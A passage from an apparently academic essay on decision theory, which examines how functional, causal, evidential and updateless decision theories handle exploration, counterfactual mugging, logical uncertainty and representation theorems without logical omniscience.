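| | Market expects 10 (*p* = 0.01) | Market expects 5 (*p* = 0.99) |
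|---|---|---|
| Agent returns 5 | 0.006 | 0.104 |
| Agent returns 10 | 0.011 | 0.109 |

For any fixed *p*, returning 10 is worth 0.005 more than returning 5. The agent can look up *p*, so it treats *p* as a constant. Exploring doesn't change *p* either, because the market does not know which days the agent will explore. Whether the agent usually returns 5 or 10, it does better on the days when it returns 10, so it learns to return 10. With very rare exploration, it earns about 0.010 a day. If it returned 5 and the market expected this, it would earn about 0.105 a day, roughly ten times as much.

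The market's forecast depends on what the agent's function generally does. If the function returned 5 every day, traders would learn to expect 5. FDT is meant to preserve this sort of dependence, but exploration removes it from the agent's data. The agent learns about its less usual action only on days when traders did not expect it, so the forecast did not reflect it.

Hebbar's rule for inferring a logical graph leads to the same conclusion. Whatever triggers exploration is related to the agent's action but independent of the forecast, so the action is not upstream of the forecast. Exploration is close to the randomised experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe for learning causal effects. This makes it good for finding out what an action causes, but also unable to detect that an action and a forecast share a source.

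A similar thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma when an opponent of comparable power tries to imitate the agent. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and both players start by cooperating and get 2 each. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns that defecting pays and defects more often. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

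A much more powerful predictor could work out when the agent will explore. If its forecast replaces *p*, returning 5 earns 0.105 and returning 10 earns 0.010, even on exploration days, so the agent learns to return 5. An agent who chooses by conditional expectation therefore takes one box only if the predictor knows something about her choice that she doesn't. If the forecast rests on information she already has, she has taken that information into account and learns nothing more about the forecast from her act. Equation (4) has no such restriction, as long as the dependency graph contains an arrow from her function to the forecast.

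### Betting against counterfactual expectations

An FDT agent could respond by keeping her graph and ignoring conditional expectations. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that this is irrational whenever the graph and the conditional expectations give different values for an action she might take, because someone could then sell her a series of bets that is sure to lose her money. His argument applies to any theory that evaluates actions with counterfactuals, whether they are based on physical causation or logical dependence.

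Newcomb's problem with a causal agent shows how the bets work. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will one-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that the closed box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.8%. Her counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is therefore $108,000, while her conditional expectation is $990,000.

1. Before she chooses, a bookmaker offers her a bet for $20. If she takes both boxes, the bet is void and he keeps the $20. If she takes one box, he pays her $1 for every $1,000 by which her winnings exceed $108,000, and she pays him at the same rate if they fall short.
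2. She evaluates this bet with her ordinary probabilities. Given one-boxing, she expects to gain $882 from it, and one-boxing has a probability of 10%. The bet is worth $88.20 to her, so she buys it.
3. While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $10.
4. She now evaluates her options with counterfactual expectations. If she were to take one box, she would expect to win $108,000, so the bet would be worth nothing. If she were to take both boxes, the bet would be void. She is better off selling in either case.
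5. She has paid $20 and received $10, so she has lost $10 whatever she chose.

The bookmaker uses only her two expectations and her probability of one-boxing, all of which she knows too, so he doesn't need to know what she will do. She also learns nothing between the two offers, unless deciding counts as learning. Even then, she sells the bet back whatever she decides, so she could have seen in advance that buying it was a mistake.

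The argument assumes that the agent gives the action a positive probability just before she chooses. It also assumes that she prices bets by her ordinary probabilities beforehand, but evaluates any bet that is part of the choice by her counterfactual expectations. Finally, it assumes that buying the bet doesn't change what she is likely to do or what she expects to follow from the action. The bookmaker can make this last assumption more plausible by keeping the stakes small, as he does here by paying only a thousandth of the difference.

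Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which an agent following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a sequence of choices in which the agent is certain to lose money.

The first premise is the easiest to reject. An agent who is certain that she will not take one box would pay nothing for the bet. Many causal decision theorists would say that she should be certain, since she can work out what her own theory recommends. But an agent with limited time often can't work this out before she has to choose, and a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who may not follow it.

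A subtler objection is that the bookmaker may have no guaranteed profit against an agent who takes some actions only when an exploration rule forces her to. If she intends to take both boxes, the bet matters only when the rule makes her take one. She may sell the bet back when she takes both boxes and it is void, but still hold it when she is forced to take one. One can reply that CDT still advises her to sell the bet if she takes one box, so the advice is bad even if her exploration rule keeps her from following it.

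The amount at stake also shrinks with the probability of the action. If the agent's probability of one-boxing is 0.1% instead of 10%, the same kind of bet is worth only about 98 cents to her. The standard for a logical inductor tolerates limited losses, so under it an agent could reasonably let the two expectations differ for a long time for actions she hardly ever takes.

FDT avoids the bet in Newcomb's problem because its value for one-boxing equals the conditional expectation of $990,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the two values can differ. An agent who doesn't know her own desires regards smoking as evidence of the lesion, so her conditional expectation for smoking is lower than the value she calculates by intervening on her logical node. The bookmaker can exploit that difference while she remains undecided, but it disappears if she has already noticed her craving. Demski's argument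 therefore works against FDT only when the agent doesn't know her desires, but that is the version of the problem in which FDT was supposed to do better than EDT.

### Equal in practice, but not by definition

Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every situation the agent really faces, without the agent computing one from the other. It would be simplest to use only conditional expectations, but he resists this because of Troll Bridge, where an agent who conditions on crossing can prove that the bridge will explode.

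Suppose that the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and both 0 for staying off the bridge. The argument against crossing starts from the supposition that there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The circular argument therefore fails, and the agent never finds the proof. The conditional expectation stays at 10, so the bookmaker has no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

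The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who does not decide as EDT recommends. Since EDT agents don't cross either, nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer look foolish.

He still has to explain why the two expectations would agree. He first considers a permissive theory with only one firm requirement, that the counterfactual for the action actually taken must match what actually happened. He shows why this is too weak with a repeated Newcomb's problem, in which the open box contains $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the closed box if she expects one-boxing. Traders disagree about what each choice would bring:

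| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical view | 10 × P(one-boxing) | 1 + 10 × P(one-boxing) |
| Logical view | 10 | 1 |

If the agent is sure to take both boxes, both views predict that she will get $1, so her choice doesn't help decide between them. If she is instead equally likely to take one box or both, the physical view values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. Suppose she takes one box and gets $10. The logical view was right about the action she took, but the physical view, which dominates the market, now implies that she would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and nothing she observes can refute this. Traders who bet one share on each of the logical view's claims gain $5 on the one-boxing claim and lose $5 on the two-boxing claim. They break even despite having the better theory, so the agent may never learn to take one box.

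If the market had cancelled the bets on the action she didn't take, those traders would have kept their $5. They would also have gained $5 if she had taken both boxes, since they would have bet on $1 when the price was $6. Cancelling bets therefore allows the logical view to win, although it also protected the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem. That trader was safe because the agent never took the other action, whereas here the agent is uncertain enough to take each action some of the time.

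Demski suggests two ways to get this result without failing at Troll Bridge. One is to add requirements that bring counterfactual expectations into line with conditional ones over time, without forcing them to follow every proof. The other is to introduce "basic" conditional bets. Traders build an ordinary bet on A given B from shares in "A and B" and in B, so a proof that B implies A immediately fixes its price. A basic conditional bet would be a separate contract. The market would still cancel it if B turned out false, but a proof that crossing leads to disaster would not by itself fix its price. If the agent kept crossing safely, the price could keep reflecting that experience.

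This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, the ratio of P(A and B) to P(B), even when P(B) is positive. Philosophers who reject the formula as a definition usually still accept it then. Demski also thinks the agent would probably need a chicken rule, since it learns nothing from the bets about actions it never takes. He says he has not yet constructed either version.

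### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the evidential approach. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent assigns probabilities to many possible "universes", each of which describes how the agent behaves and how the rest of the world responds. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, calculated from the conditional probability of each observation given each action. The paper calls this an *embedded best response*. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside in a footnote, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

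For these conditional probabilities to exist, the agent must give a positive probability to every possible history of actions and observations. This condition is called a "grain of uncertainty". The agent can easily meet it by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

With suitable starting beliefs, such agents can learn to cooperate with a copy. In one example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent random draw. Suppose, for illustration, that the first probability is 10%, and that the chance of a randomly drawn policy still defecting halves with each early round. Both agents defect at first. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a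 copy has risen to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 47%

After four rounds the probability is 64%. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once it is above 50%, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. They never have to suppose anything impossible. But if they start with too low a probability that they are copies, they defect forever.

The grain of uncertainty guarantees that the agent can condition on each action, but not that the resulting expectations are accurate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's beliefs give the true universe some weight, its predictions converge to the truth, but only for the actions it actually takes. An agent may hold a "dogmatic belief" that any change in its behaviour would bring catastrophe, and so never make the change that would test that belief. They show that when agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any deterministic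 behaviour can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. An agent that always returns 5 could therefore meet their condition by giving 10 a tiny positive probability and expecting no reward from it.

It also matters where the positive probability comes from. If the agent can return 10 only in the random universe, conditioning on 10 makes it certain that it lives in that universe. Rewards there are random too, so the agent learns nothing about what 10 is worth in its actual universe. Demski and Garrabrant's agent made a similar mistake when it judged the right-hand path by what would happen if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

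Meulemans and colleagues conclude that their agents need robust exploration. They report that curiosity about useful information is often too weak to overcome a dogmatic belief, and they mention Thompson sampling as a more active method, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and acts as if it were true. They leave it to future research to adapt this method to agents who reason about their own copies. This may be hard, because if two copies pick hypotheses independently, each will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and both may learn to defect.

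An agent's uncertainty about its own action also disappears in the limit. As it learns to predict its own deterministic policy correctly, its probability for every other action falls to zero, which leaves probabilities conditional on those actions undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them by taking the limit of a series of beliefs in which every action still has positive probability. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it and its twin will both cooperate. If the small remaining probability is on both defecting, it expects that if it defects, its twin will too, so it cooperates. If the remaining probability is on the agent defecting alone, it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, so it defects. Both series converge to certainty that both will cooperate, so that certainty doesn't determine the expected payoff of defecting.

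Meulemans and colleagues give all the agents a shared standard, a probability distribution over the allowed universes that encodes how the agents' policies are related. The agents use this distribution to evaluate actions they never take. It plays much the same role as FDT's dependency graph and, like the graph, comes from outside the theory.

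## Acting as if a known mathematical fact were still unknown

Sometimes an agent does better on average by acting as if she had not learned something she knows. Parfit's hitchhiker does this when she pays the driver after reaching the city, though she has already benefited from being rescued. In the counterfactual mugging problem, the agent pays even though she knows she will never receive the benefit.

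### A coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes an honest and reliable predictor who tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. It landed tails, and he asks for the $100.

Paying now gets her nothing. Nesov even stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so she can't hope that a copy of her collects the money elsewhere. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

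0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her for refusing. She hears of it only after the coin has landed, so she can't bind herself in time.

One reader compared this to a lottery. A neighbour pays $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. He picks the wrong one and asks you for the $100. Most people would probably pay him, but they also have a separate reason to, which is to stay on good terms with a neighbour.

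Under Equation (4), an FDT agent pays the predictor. She sets the node for what she does when asked, and the probability of heads stays at 50% because the equation doesn't condition on her observation. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing $0. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, contrasts this kind of choice with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal. An agent following that theory takes everything she has observed as given, so she refuses.

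### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a predictor asks an agent for $100 because this digit is even. He says he would have paid her $10,000 if it had been odd and he had predicted that she would pay in the even case. If she has not worked out the digit, she gives each parity 50%, so a policy of paying seems to have an expected value of $4,950. But the digit could never have been odd, so judging the policy "beforehand" can only mean judging it before doing the calculation.

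The argument for paying is that an agent would want to commit to it before doing the calculation. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) gives the example of a programmer who thinks the millionth digit is equally likely to be odd or even. She would want her program to pay even after it finds a proof that the digit is even. A program that refused would be *reflectively unstable*, meaning that an earlier version of it would have wanted to rewrite it. Updateless choice was supposed to make such rewriting unnecessary. The essay infers that an agent may have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical claims forever, and accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. It calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks whether it can be avoided.

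The most direct objection is that no possible world contains the reward. With a coin, the agent can say that she is paying for what would have happened in a world where it landed heads, but a world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd contains a contradiction. This objection won't persuade someone who values paying because of what she believed earlier, since she couldn't tell then which parity was impossible.

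It is also unclear what the predictor predicts. Suppose he uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and wants to know whether the agent would have paid if that digit had been even. If he runs her program unchanged, she calculates that the digit is odd. An agent whose rule is "pay only if the digit is odd" would then appear willing to pay, although she would refuse whenever he asked for money. Nesov's predictor therefore edits her program so that the parity calculation returns "even", then runs it.

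A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit were even, because the result depends on how the predictor edits her code. This difficulty arises only if she calculates the parity herself, since if she learns it from a message, the predictor can run her program on a false message. The commenter also suggested that an agent who has calculated "even" might be the edited copy, in which case her result is no evidence about pi. She would then have an ordinary reason to pay, much as Neal's one-boxer has an ordinary reason to take one box when she can't tell whether she is the simulation.

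Another objection is that whether the agent should pay depends on an arbitrary choice of what she starts out not knowing. Readers asked Nesov whether she should also pay because 0 is even. Presumably she should not, since nobody who could build her was ever unsure of that. But then an agent should refuse if her programmers had already looked up the 10,000th digit, while an otherwise identical agent should pay if hers had not. A predictor who knows the digits could also ask only about even ones and collect $100 every time. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the predictor doesn't choose the digit to his own advantage. Someone proposed that the predictor toss a coin to decide whether even or odd digits lose, which would be fair but would make the problem about a coin again rather than a mathematical fact.

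### What the equation leaves to *P*

The FDT agent's answer depends on what her probability distribution *P* says about the digit. Let *q* be the probability that *P* gives to an even digit. If her graph has an arrow from her node to the prediction and none to the digit, paying is worth

−$100*q* + $10,000(1 − *q*) = $10,000 − $10,100*q*

and refusing is worth nothing. She pays if *q* is below about 99%.

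If the predictor tells her that the digit is even, his message is an observation. It goes into the name of the node and leaves *P* unchanged, so *q* is still 50% and she pays. If she works out the digit and revises *P* accordingly, *q* rises to 1, paying is worth −$100, and she refuses. Equation (4) doesn't specify whether the result of a calculation counts as an observation or as an improvement to *P*. She can't keep every result out of *P*, because Yudkowsky and Soares want *P* to assign most probability to the correct value of 6288 + 1048. The version of FDT that infers its graph from conditional independence doesn't pay in the logical case either without an extra rule against updating on logical facts.

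### A bit the agent knows and the predictor does not

The same difficulty arises without any impossible supposition. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor and takes either 5 or 10. A fair random bit *b* is 0 or 1. The agent knows *b*, while a much more powerful predictor knows everything relevant except *b*. Formally, *b* is the truth value of a sentence that Peano arithmetic (PA) doesn't settle, so both values are consistent with PA. The agent's utility is

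(action + *b* × 100 × *r*) / 1000

where *r* is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if *b* = 0. If *b* is 1, she gains a lot from being the kind of agent who would have taken 5 if *b* had been 0. With an accurate predictor, the four possible policies give these results:

| Policy | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
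| Take 5 if *b* = 0, 10 if *b* = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if *b* = 0, 5 if *b* = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent who chooses by conditional expectation learns to take 10 almost always. When *b* is 0, the prediction doesn't affect her utility, so taking 10 is better. When *b* is 1, the prediction is about what she would have done if *b* had been 0, which her present action doesn't change, so taking 10 is still better. She averages 0.010 when she could have averaged 0.0575.

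In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem with a logical inductor, the agent went wrong because the predictor could not foresee when she would explore. Here the predictor can foresee this, and she goes wrong because she already knows *b*. If she had to act before learning *b*, she would learn to take 5, which would be worth 0.055 on average. If she could anticipate the problem, she would commit to taking 5 whenever *b* turned out to be 0.

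People face similar problems when they keep secrets. Someone who has nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that her silence reveals nothing when she does have a secret. Refusing is somewhat worse for her today and benefits her only in situations she is not in. Poker players bluff for much the same reason.

### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

An ordinary Bayesian agent can solve the problem involving the bit *b*. She starts with a *prior*, her probability distribution before any evidence, and conditions it on her observations to get her current beliefs. To choose updatelessly, she goes back to the prior, in which *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The prior already contains all her beliefs about how her policy affects the prediction.

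A logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 are not its prices on day 1 conditioned on a list of theorems. As Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem*, traders learn many logical facts by running their own calculations, so the price of a claim about a remote digit of pi can approach $0 or $1 even though the inductor never explicitly conditions on the digit. Once a computation has returned 0, there is no reasonable way to use the inductor to find the prices it would have set if the computation had returned 1.

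Using the prices from day 1 doesn't help, because they may be nonsense. An agent who relied on them wouldn't know the digit, but she also wouldn't know what her policies lead to.

One attempt to get around this used *Universal Inductors*, which assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits and have no theorems built in. The hope was that an agent could hold such beliefs fixed and treat theorems as evidence. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that the design confused ignorance about which logical theory was true with ignorance about the results of computations, and made the agent updateless only about the first. Benson-Tilsen notes that traders in a universal inductor also do calculations internally.

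Benson-Tilsen describes the problem as a change in what the agent cares about. Before she knows the digit, she weighs gains in worlds where it is odd against losses in worlds where it is even. Once she learns that it is even, she gives the odd worlds no weight. Her earlier and later selves then disagree about what to do, almost as if they had different goals. He asks for a "thin" prior, whose set of logical facts would stay fixed even as the agent computes its probabilities more precisely. The prior would still have to contain enough to predict what different policies lead to, and let the agent use the results of later calculations. It is hard to see how an agent could work out a policy's consequences without learning new logical facts, and Benson-Tilsen leaves the problem open.

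### The 2013 workshop

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) had already tried to construct such a prior. The notes start from a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit and a "smart" one that finds its value as obvious as 1 = 1. It seems the stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse. But if the stupid agent writes the smart one, it will write one that pays. The participants wanted an agent that inherits its creators' ignorance when it faces counterfactual mugging, but still calculates the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

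Their first idea was to build theories at random, one axiom at a time, and reject an axiom only if it led to a contradiction with a short proof. This would allow inconsistent theories whose contradictions have only long proofs. The idea failed because a theory can reach a point where adding either an axiom or its negation leads to a contradiction with a short proof, so the construction can't continue.

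They then tried scoring each theory by how many consistency requirements it met, and counting "If A, then B" as true if the best-scoring theory containing A also contained B. But PA is compatible both with the claim that PA is consistent and with the claim that it is inconsistent. Adding either claim to PA gives a theory with a perfect score, so the rule implies both that PA is consistent if it holds and that PA is inconsistent if it holds.

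The version they considered successful uses proof lengths. It takes several theories, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", and gives each a weight. One of these two theories is inconsistent, but its shorter proofs may still be sensible. The method draws valid proofs at random from the theories, favoring shorter ones. The probability that action *a* leads to utility *u* is the share of proofs concluding "if the agent does *a*, its utility is *u*" among the proofs that derive some utility from *a*.

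An agent that used these probabilities to choose an action directly would take an ordinary bet on the digit at even odds without first calculating it. In the notes, the agent therefore chooses a program to run, an idea from Wei Dai. A program that calculates the digit before betting does better than one that guesses. In counterfactual mugging, a program that pays does better than one that refuses, because the probabilities still treat both parities as possible.

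This agent behaves as the participants wanted, but only if someone supplies suitable theories and weights, and that choice reintroduces the arbitrary starting ignorance. The agent also relies on short proofs to show what an action would lead to. Eisenstat's later counterexample gives a good reason to distrust this method, because the only short proof about the better action is misleading.

### Averages and early prices

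Another approach replaces the prior with a series of similar problems. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski considers an agent who faces counterfactual mugging with one digit of pi after another. About half of the digits are even, so always paying earns about $4,950 per problem, while always refusing earns nothing. The agent adopts the strategy that would have done best on average so far. Finding that strategy requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which Demski assumes is given.

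The agent can know every digit and still pay. But if the series contains only the problems with even digits, paying loses $100 each time, so she refuses. She faces the same situation in both series. Demski says that the choice of series plays a role similar to a prior, and suggests picking the broader series when nothing favours the narrower one.

Later that year, Demski proposed a more direct method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On day *n*, the agent uses her logical inductor's prices from a much earlier day, *f*(*n*), to choose a policy, which is a program that takes today's prices as input and returns an action. Today's prices therefore affect her action only through a policy chosen without them. In the problem with the bit, the early prices do not yet settle *b*, so she should learn to choose the policy worth 0.0575. In counterfactual mugging, she eventually learns to pay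 whenever the digit is too hard for the inductor to work out by day *f*(*n*).

How well this works then depends on *f*. Demski's example is a logarithm. If the base is 10, an agent on day 1,000,000 chooses her policy using the prices from day 6, which are unlikely to be any good. If *f* grows faster, the early prices become sensible sooner, but they also reflect more digits, and she refuses to pay for those. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" that offers no guidance on choosing *f*. It doesn't help with Troll Bridge either, because for any *f* that keeps growing, the early market's prices eventually reflect the proof that crossing leads to disaster.

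A reader later asked whether an even earlier market could choose *f*. Another commenter, Martín Soto, replied that adding earlier markets only moves the trade-off. An early market is chaotic because it has learned too little, while a later one has learned so much that an agent using it refuses to pay. Nobody can separate the useful facts from the harmful ones without first thinking about both. This seems right for a fully general method, though an agent who mostly meets one kind of problem might find an *f* that works well for that kind.

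Diffractor's ten-part sequence *UDT1.01* (2024) tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, and presents an algorithm in its eighth part.

### Paying every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) questions whether an agent should be updateless forever. Suppose the predictor comes back every week, asks for another $100 and says he is still using the original coin toss. If it had landed heads, he would have brought $10,000 every week. If each dollar is always worth the same to the agent, the calculation never changes, and an updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks she has paid $10,000. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish about paying by then, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of the coin.

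His main argument is that updateless choice can prevent learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior includes strange possibilities. In his example, the agent starts out 50% confident that she will find herself in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update. She turns out to be on Earth, but still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because of the lizards. A reader of Nesov's original essay had raised a similar worry by imagining a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. Refusing is the better policy if the agent's prior assigns a probability of more than about 33% to the second predictor and the rest to the first.

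Demski considers requiring the agent to update on every fact eventually, but with a delay, so that she would pay for a while and then stop. He doesn't fully endorse this rule. Its obvious drawback is that an agent who knows she will stop paying has a reason to rewrite herself so that she continues. He replies that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves. Such a proof is called a *tiling theorem*, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic ones for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*. Demski also thinks that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite herself anyway, out of ignorance. If she is still working out which prior she ought to have, she should not bind herself forever to the one she started with. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* mentions that an agent might revise her prior when she becomes aware of new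 possibilities or when she reflects on how to set priors.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the agent in the heads branch bargains with the agent in the tails branch. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. She maximises the product of her final wealth in the two branches, a standard rule for fair bargains, rather than the average. If she pays twice, she ends up with $20,500 in one branch and $300 in the other, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives $30,500 and $200, with a product of 6,100,000, so she pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that this is hand-wavy. The agent in the tails branch gets nothing in return for her money, so she would agree only as part of some larger deal.

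One commenter suggests that the agent stay updateless about physical facts, such as the coin toss, but learn logical facts, such as the digit of pi, in the usual way. The commenter expects this to follow from a formal condition on learning, but has not proved it. The agent would then keep paying in the coin case and eventually stop paying in the digit case. That fits the intuition that worlds where pi is different matter less than worlds where the coin landed differently. But an agent who has not yet calculated the digit still expects to gain $4,950 by committing to pay, so she has a reason to rewrite herself before she does the calculation.

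## Expected utility without logical omniscience

In the digit-of-pi version of counterfactual mugging, the agent's expected $4,950 depends on her assigning a 50% probability to the digit being odd, when it is in fact even. Under FDT, she should maximise expected utility calculated this way, but the usual justification for maximising expected utility does not apply to an agent with such beliefs.

That justification is a *representation theorem*. It starts from conditions on preferences that seem reasonable. One is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem shows that an agent who meets the conditions chooses as if she were weighting utilities by probabilities and taking the option with the highest total. The conditions normally include logical omniscience. *Impossible states at work* explains that models of choice inherit this assumption from the models of belief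 they build on.

### Savage's remote digit

Savage proved one of the best-known representation theorems in 1954. In his theory, a *state* is a complete way the world might be, and an action assigns an outcome to every state. Suppose again that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. One ticket pays $100 if that digit is a 7, and another pays $100 whatever happens. The digit is a 7 in every state, so both tickets pay $100 in every state, and the theory treats buying the first and buying the second as the same action. An agent who would pay $10 for the first ticket and $100 for the second violates the theory, although her prices seem sensible if she has not calculated the digit.

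Savage himself raised this difficulty in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

To decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, the agent needs to know how likely it is to improve her bet. A coherent agent already gives the correct digit probability 1, so the calculation cannot improve her bet. Any other agent has to estimate the calculation's value, which itself takes some calculation.

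The philosopher Ian Hacking responded that year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He observed that the problem is general, because it concerns everything that follows from what a person knows. He proposed requiring coherence only in what she has worked out. If she knows a claim, she must give it probability 1. If she knows that two claims exclude each other, the probability she gives to one or the other being true must equal the sum of their probabilities. She may know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because she has not yet put the two together.

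Suppose ten tickets are for sale, one for each possible value of the digit, and the winning ticket pays $1. If she would pay 12 cents for each, buying all ten would cost her $1.20 and return $1, and she can see this without calculating the digit. If she would pay 10 cents for each, her prices are acceptable, even though nine of the tickets are necessarily worthless. Once she has calculated the digit, she must value the winning ticket at $1 and the others at nothing.

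These rules are very permissive. She could price the ticket for 3 at 91 cents and the other nine at 1 cent each, since those prices also add up to $1. The rules do not require her to calculate anything, so she can comply more easily by thinking less. In FDT's terms, Hacking lets *P* give every possible output of her function a positive probability until she works out the answer, but he does not say what the probabilities should be or explain the dependency graph. His agent also needs a new argument for maximising expected utility, because she may value Savage's two tickets differently.

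### Does Joyce's theorem cover FDT?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's 1999 representation theorem. It concerns how an agent ranks prospects by preference and by likelihood when she supposes that some condition holds. If these rankings satisfy Joyce's axioms, she values prospects by their expected utility under that supposition.

The theorem allows for more than one kind of supposition, including evidential conditioning and causal intervention. Joyce concluded that evidential and causal decision theorists value prospects in the same way and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this conclusion applies equally to FDT, which also requires suppositions to respect logical dependence.

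But the theorem also assumes that the propositions the agent believes form an algebra, as in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, on which Joyce builds. In this algebra, two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible situations express the same proposition, so all impossible sentences express a single proposition. If the agent's function returns "one box", then "the function returns 'both'" expresses the same proposition as "6288 + 1048 = 7337", and she could not suppose one without supposing the other.

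She could not coherently suppose either. Supposing a proposition means giving it probability 1, but coherent probabilities give the impossible proposition probability 0 under every supposition. This sharpens Schwarz's complaint that the theorem requires suppositions to preserve coherence.

A defender of FDT can choose a different algebra, one that treats "the function returns 'both'" as an unanalysed sentence, as Garber did with "T implies E". The algebra then contains situations in which the sentence is true, so the agent can suppose it, and Joyce's theorem can apply if the agent's rankings meet his axioms. This is probably the best way to understand the claim that the theorem covers FDT. Such an algebra is enough for the small graph of Newcomb's problem, where nothing else in the model rules out either output.

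The difficulty returns if the agent adds the steps of her own program to the model. If the algebra is consistent with what those steps imply, it no longer contains a situation in which the function returns "both". She must still be omniscient about "and", "or" and "not". Nobody knows a quick way to check every long combination of these, and none exists if P is not equal to NP.

Beliefs about unproved mathematical claims therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions only if the model leaves out most of the mathematics connecting those claims. Even then, the theorem shows only that some probabilities and utilities fit the preferences an agent already has, so she cannot use it to work out how likely her twin is to cooperate. The dependency graph belongs to the "epistemic perspective", which Joyce left open.

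### Lipman's impossible states

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, the economist Barton Lipman (1999) models agents who do not know every logical or mathematical implication of what they know. He keeps expected utility but enlarges the set of states so that it can include logically impossible ones, such as a state in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3.

Savage's two tickets then become different actions. If the agent assigns a total probability of 10% to states where the digit is 7, the first ticket is worth $10 to her and the second is worth $100. She maximises expected utility in the usual way, over a larger set of states. Nolan used impossible worlds to say which counterpossibles are true, but here the impossible states only need to explain her choices.

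Lipman derives an agent's states, probabilities and utilities together from her preferences, instead of deciding in advance which impossible states to include. This gives her logic the same basis as her utilities. In an earlier working paper, Lipman explained that logicians had proposed many kinds of nonstandard worlds, but that none was obviously the right one for describing agents who are not logically omniscient.

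His illustration is a set of conditions on preferences under which the agent reasons by a version of a logic that Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom published in 1979. In their system, one can superimpose two ordinary worlds and count a sentence as true if it is true in either. A sentence and its negation can then both be true, but their conjunction is false because it is true in neither original world. This is a good description of someone who has not put two beliefs together, but not of someone who is unsure about a digit of pi, at least if the ordinary worlds obey arithmetic. The true claim about the digit then holds in both worlds and its negation in neither, so uncertainty about the digit requires stranger states than a superposition of such worlds.

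Lipman's representation exists under what he calls "very weak conditions", so it applies widely but rules out very little. An agent who would pay $90 for the first ticket can also be represented, with 90% probability on the states in which the digit is a 7. The representation alone gives no reason to think that she is overconfident, or that she should change her mind after thinking longer.

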